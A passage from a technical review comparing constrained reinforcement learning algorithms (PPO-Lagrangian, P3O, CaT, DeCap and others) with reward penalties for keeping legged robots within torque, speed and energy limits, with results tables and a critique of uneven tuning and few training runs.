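| PPO without the limit | – | 24.96 | 533 |
| N-P3O | 1 | 24.13 | 0.49 |
| P3O | 5 | 24.13 | 0.96 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 5 | 23.68 | 0.99 |
| CRPO | 5 | 22.28 | 0.96 |
| N-IPO | 5 | 24.67 | 1.33 |
| FOCOPS | 5 | 22.65 | 15.82 |

FOCOPS computes the best permitted change to the policy and then fits the network to it. Every constrained algorithm in the table except plain P3O uses normalisation, which rescales the estimated advantages for reward and cost to the same spread before combining them. N-P3O, which adds this step to P3O, removed 99.9% of the violations, lost 3% of the reward and worked with the first setting.

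This is weaker evidence against penalties than it looks. P3O penalises only the excess over the limit, but here the limit on violations was zero, so its objective was an ordinary fixed penalty on every violation. Without normalisation, Lee and colleagues had to search for the penalty weight. A weight of 1 still left 62 violations per episode, and they had to raise it to 120 to get below one. With normalisation, a weight of 1 was enough.

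PPO-Lagrangian was much harder to set up. The first attempt had only 0.02 violations per episode, but its reward was just 1.69. With a limit of zero, the multiplier could only rise, and it soon outweighed the task. Starting from a lower multiplier fixed this. Lee and colleagues also tried freezing the multiplier, which turns it into a fixed weight. One frozen value gave a reward of 25.05 with 4.4 violations per episode, while a higher one gave a reward of 1.81. A fixed weight could thus remove 99% of the violations without losing reward, but only if set in the right range.

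The definition of a violation also affects the result. N-P3O exceeded the limit about 0.5 times per episode when the cost counted each moment over the limit, and 2.8 times when the cost was the squared excess, but the average excess was about a third smaller in the second case. The second policy could be better for wear, because a gear may survive several slight overloads more easily than one large one.

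A test on a real robot with wheels on its legs included PPO with a penalty for breaking the limit, which the simulated comparison had left out. Lee and colleagues set limits of 6 radians per second and 75 newton metres for the leg joints, well below what the motors can do, and had the robot drive over a block 20 centimetres high. With N-P3O, the robot slowed down before stepping off the block. It briefly broke the speed limit twice and never exceeded the torque limit. With penalised PPO, it sped up before the drop and broke both limits much more often.

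In a second test, the robot walked sideways at its top speed. With N-P3O it took longer, slower strides and broke the joint-speed limit less often, while following the command about equally well (an average error of 0.28 metres per second against 0.30).

The penalties in this test grew with the square of the excess, so they were mild for small violations. Turning one joint half a radian per second too fast lost 0.025 per step, while following the commands perfectly earned 2. N-P3O counted any excess as a full violation, and a penalty that did the same might have narrowed the gap. The published version of the study, *Exploring Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2024), extends the comparison to three robot models and also favours constraints.

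### An energy limit for BRUCE

Huang and colleagues limited energy use directly and tested the result on a real robot, the small humanoid BRUCE. Their method, ECO, uses PPO-Lagrangian with two constraints, one on energy and one that keeps the left and right steps alike. They compared it with PPO trained with an energy penalty, and with model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short way ahead using a physical model of the robot. The table gives averages over ten 10-second runs.

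| Controller | Speed | Motor power |
|---|---|---|
| Model predictive control | 0.124 m/s | 9.1 W |
| PPO with energy penalty | 0.126 m/s | 3.9 W |
| ECO | 0.122 m/s | 1.7 W |

The policy with the penalty used 2.2 times as much power as ECO, and model predictive control used 5.2 times as much. Huang and colleagues give ratios of 2.3 and about 6, based on the energy accumulated over a run. They selected these recordings from a larger number of experiments to make the speeds comparable.

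In simulation, the policy with the penalty used only 1.3 to 1.8 times as much power as ECO, depending on the speed and the simulator. These figures are all for mechanical power, so BRUCE's battery would not last 2.2 times as long with ECO. In simulated push tests, ECO withstood about as much force as the policy with the penalty, so it didn't save energy by making the robot easier to knock over.

Huang and colleagues tuned the penalty more thoroughly than most. They tried nine weights, eight of them between 0.01 and 0.1, but none worked well. However, each weight stayed fixed throughout training, whereas ECO's multiplier started at zero, so the robot could begin learning to walk before energy mattered much. As with the Minitaur, this head start may explain some of ECO's advantage.

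Huang and colleagues also had to search for the right limit for the constraint. The policy with the penalty used about 100 joules in a 24-second episode, so they tried limits of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 joules. They chose 60, the lowest at which the robot learned within 1,500 rounds of training to stay upright about as long as with the penalty. Each trial took about four hours. In a finer search, 50 joules also worked. Faster walking needed limits of 70 and 80 joules.

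The aim was to find the lowest energy at which BRUCE could still walk well, which an energy limit expresses only indirectly. Setting a minimum for task performance, like the Minitaur's minimum speed, would have made the search for the lowest energy part of training.

Huang and colleagues also compared four constrained algorithms with the energy limit set at 60 joules, training each ten times. PPO-Lagrangian settled at the limit and kept the robot upright for almost the whole episode. P3O met both constraints but took longer to learn. IPO exceeded the energy limit with one setting, and with another it met the limit but the robot fell sooner. CRPO met both constraints, but its training was unstable.

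PPO-Lagrangian was also easy to tune on BRUCE. Energy use ended near 60 joules with multiplier step sizes of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. The method had difficulties on ANYmal, probably because of the limits used there. BRUCE could get below 60 joules, so a multiplier that had risen too far could come down again. A designer who wants no violations at all may do better with P3O, while a multiplier suits an energy budget with some slack.

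### Closer contests in 2026

*LoComposition* (Kordos, Franz and colleagues, 2026) compared constraints with penalties for a Unitree Go2 on rough ground. Every version in the table below had the same reward for following commands and the same penalty on mechanical power, whose weight rose gradually during training. The versions differed only in how training treated hardware limits, such as those on torque and joint speed. One used constraints as terminations, one subtracted a penalty for any excess, and one ignored the limits. The violation rate is for whichever joint and limit was worst, and the cost of transport covers mechanical energy only.

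| Hardware limits | Violation rate | Cost of transport | Terrain level reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints | 0.5% | 0.28 | 3.1 |
| Penalties | 1.9% | 0.34 | 3.0 |
| Ignored | 53.4% | 1.53 | 2.5 |

The penalties prevented most violations, but the robot broke the torque limit about 15 times as often as with constraints, and by as much as 37.8 newton metres. It also used about a fifth more energy than with constraints. When training ignored the limits, the robot learned movements that exploited errors in the simulator. As a result, it used more than five times as much energy as with constraints, even though its reward penalised energy.

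The comparison was uneven, though. In the penalty version, Kordos and colleagues multiplied every excess over a limit by the same weight, whether the limit was in newton metres or radians per second. They tried three weights, and only one produced a stable trot. They trained that version three times per weight and the constrained version twelve times.

A penalty worked well for energy. Adding one to a version that had the constraints but no energy penalty cut the cost of transport by 76%, although the robot managed less difficult terrain (level 3.1 instead of 3.7). A real Go2 completed the hardest obstacle course in four of five attempts with the penalty and in none without it. Using constraints for hardware limits and a penalty for energy fits the distinction that Ramirez and colleagues draw between requirements and preferences.

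Penalties did better in *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues, 2026), which tested ways to make the Unitree G1 humanoid move smoothly, which should reduce wear. One baseline penalised changes in the motor commands. A second also penalised changes in those changes, as Huang and colleagues did on BRUCE. The other methods in the table set limits, including a new one called DeCap, which builds on constraints as terminations (CaT). DeCap sets tighter limits for the arms than for the legs and starts to discourage a movement at 70% of its limit. The table gives the simulated task return, then the share of time in which the commands for the arms and the legs changed too fast.

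| Method | Task return | Arms over limit | Legs over limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on changes | 39.0 | 6.20% | 6.80% |
| Penalty on changes and on their changes | 36.0 | 0.18% | 0.31% |
| CaT | 34.2 | 1.43% | 0.25% |
| N-IPO | 32.0 | 0.15% | 1.22% |
| DeCap | 35.0 | 0.12% | 0.13% |

The second penalty earned more task return than CaT, N-IPO or DeCap with its standard settings. It also gave smoother leg movements than CaT and N-IPO by every measure, and broke the limits on joint acceleration less often than either. The two penalties differed more from each other than the better one did from any of the constrained methods. However, CaT was at a disadvantage because Panchal and colleagues trained it with the leg limits for the whole body, which let the arm commands change four times as fast as DeCap allowed.

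DeCap had the fewest violations overall, but it needed tuning too. When it began to discourage movements at 50% of the limit instead of 70%, training collapsed and the arms exceeded their command limit 4% of the time. With a 90% threshold, it earned a return of 37.2, more than the better penalty, with violations of 0.2% or less.

On the real robot, arm commands changed 60% less under DeCap than under the better penalty, while leg commands changed by almost the same amount under both. The measured mechanical energy in the legs was 27% lower under DeCap. When the robot carried an unfamiliar 1.2-kilogram load in one hand, it completed every run under DeCap, but under a baseline policy an operator had to step in to keep it stable.

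Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *CRAX*, a set of simulated benchmark tasks. They used eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with ten training runs for each algorithm. The constraints concerned hazards, speed, posture and foot placement rather than energy. An algorithm won a task if it earned the highest reward among those that stayed within the limit.

| Algorithm | Tasks within the limit | Tasks won |
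|---|---|---|
| PPO, ignoring costs | 12% | 2 |
| PPO with fixed penalty | 50% | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 96% | 2 |
| PPO with PID multiplier | 79% | 1 |
| P3O | 71% | 8 |
| FOCOPS | 83% | 6 |
| CRPO | 58% | 3 |
| PPO with remaining budget in the state | 25% | 1 |

The fixed penalty kept within the limit on 88% of the easiest tasks but on only 25% of the hardest. PPO-Lagrangian met every limit at the two harder levels but earned low rewards. P3O won the most tasks but broke the limit in more than a quarter of them. How an owner would rank these algorithms depends on whether they can accept occasionally exceeding a limit.

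### Uneven tuning and few training runs

A comparison can easily mislead if the penalty weights are poorly chosen. Suppose a researcher compares the patrol robot's 60-watt limit with penalty weights of 0.005 and 0.05. The robot stays at top speed with the first weight and crawls with the second, so the limit looks far better than either. However, a weight of 0.0125 would have produced exactly the same policy as the limit.

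Real comparisons often have gaps this wide or wider between the weights they test. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ran its penalty baseline with weights of 1 and 1,000 and nothing in between. In the Minitaur experiment, neighbouring weights differed by a factor of about three, and a single step from one weight to the next took the robot from overshooting its target to standing still. A finer search can change the result, as it partly did when Mahankali and colleagues tried nine weights on a simulated Go1.

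Constraints can suffer in the same way when they are the baseline, as they were in two papers that each tested their own method against a learned multiplier. *SB-TRPO* (2025) reports that PPO-Lagrangian often collapsed to poor reward, poor safety or both on a standard set of tasks. *Learning When to Act* (2026) compared a learned multiplier with a hard override that blocks unsafe actions. On a simulated pendulum, the final policies trained with the multiplier had an average violation rate of 43%, with a spread of 49 points between runs, so some runs probably stayed within the limit while others failed badly. The override had no violations.

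Most of the evidence in favour of constraints is weakened because it comes from researchers testing their own methods. Bohez, Huang, Kordos, Panchal and their respective colleagues each found that their own method did best overall. Lee and colleagues set out to compare existing algorithms, but chose a version they had modified themselves. Tomilin and colleagues compared only other people's algorithms and found that none dominated. Their results still favour constraints over a fixed penalty when the aim is to stay within a limit, which makes that conclusion more credible than any ranking of the constrained algorithms.

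The number of training runs also matters, because the same algorithm can learn a good policy in one run and a poor one in the next. Tomilin and colleagues trained every algorithm 20 times on the easiest tasks and calculated how precise the average score would have been with fewer runs. The 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the average score with two runs, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. On two tasks, three runs gave a narrower interval than 20 did, because the first few happened to have similar scores.

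Panchal and colleagues trained each policy three times, and Bohez and colleagues four. If their results varied as much as those in the benchmark, the difference between task returns of 34 and 36 on the G1 could easily be due to chance. The gap between 143 and 251 watts on the Minitaur is harder to attribute to chance, especially since policies trained with the floor also used less power than those trained with the closest fixed weight at three other targets. Huang and colleagues trained each algorithm ten times, but reported only one policy per method on the real robot.

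Settings unrelated to constraints can also change the ranking. PPO's clipping parameter limits how far the policy can change in one update. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered it from 0.3 to 0.1 in one benchmark task, the rewards of PPO-Lagrangian, P3O and the PID version rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81, and all three overtook FOCOPS.

Few of the comparisons deliberately set requirements that conflict. The energy limits of 20 and 40 joules on BRUCE come closest, because the robot didn't learn to stay upright as well under them in the allotted training. But Huang and colleagues used those limits only to choose a setting for ECO. They didn't test the other constrained algorithms at the same limits, or measure how well the robot walked under penalties strong enough to push energy use that low.
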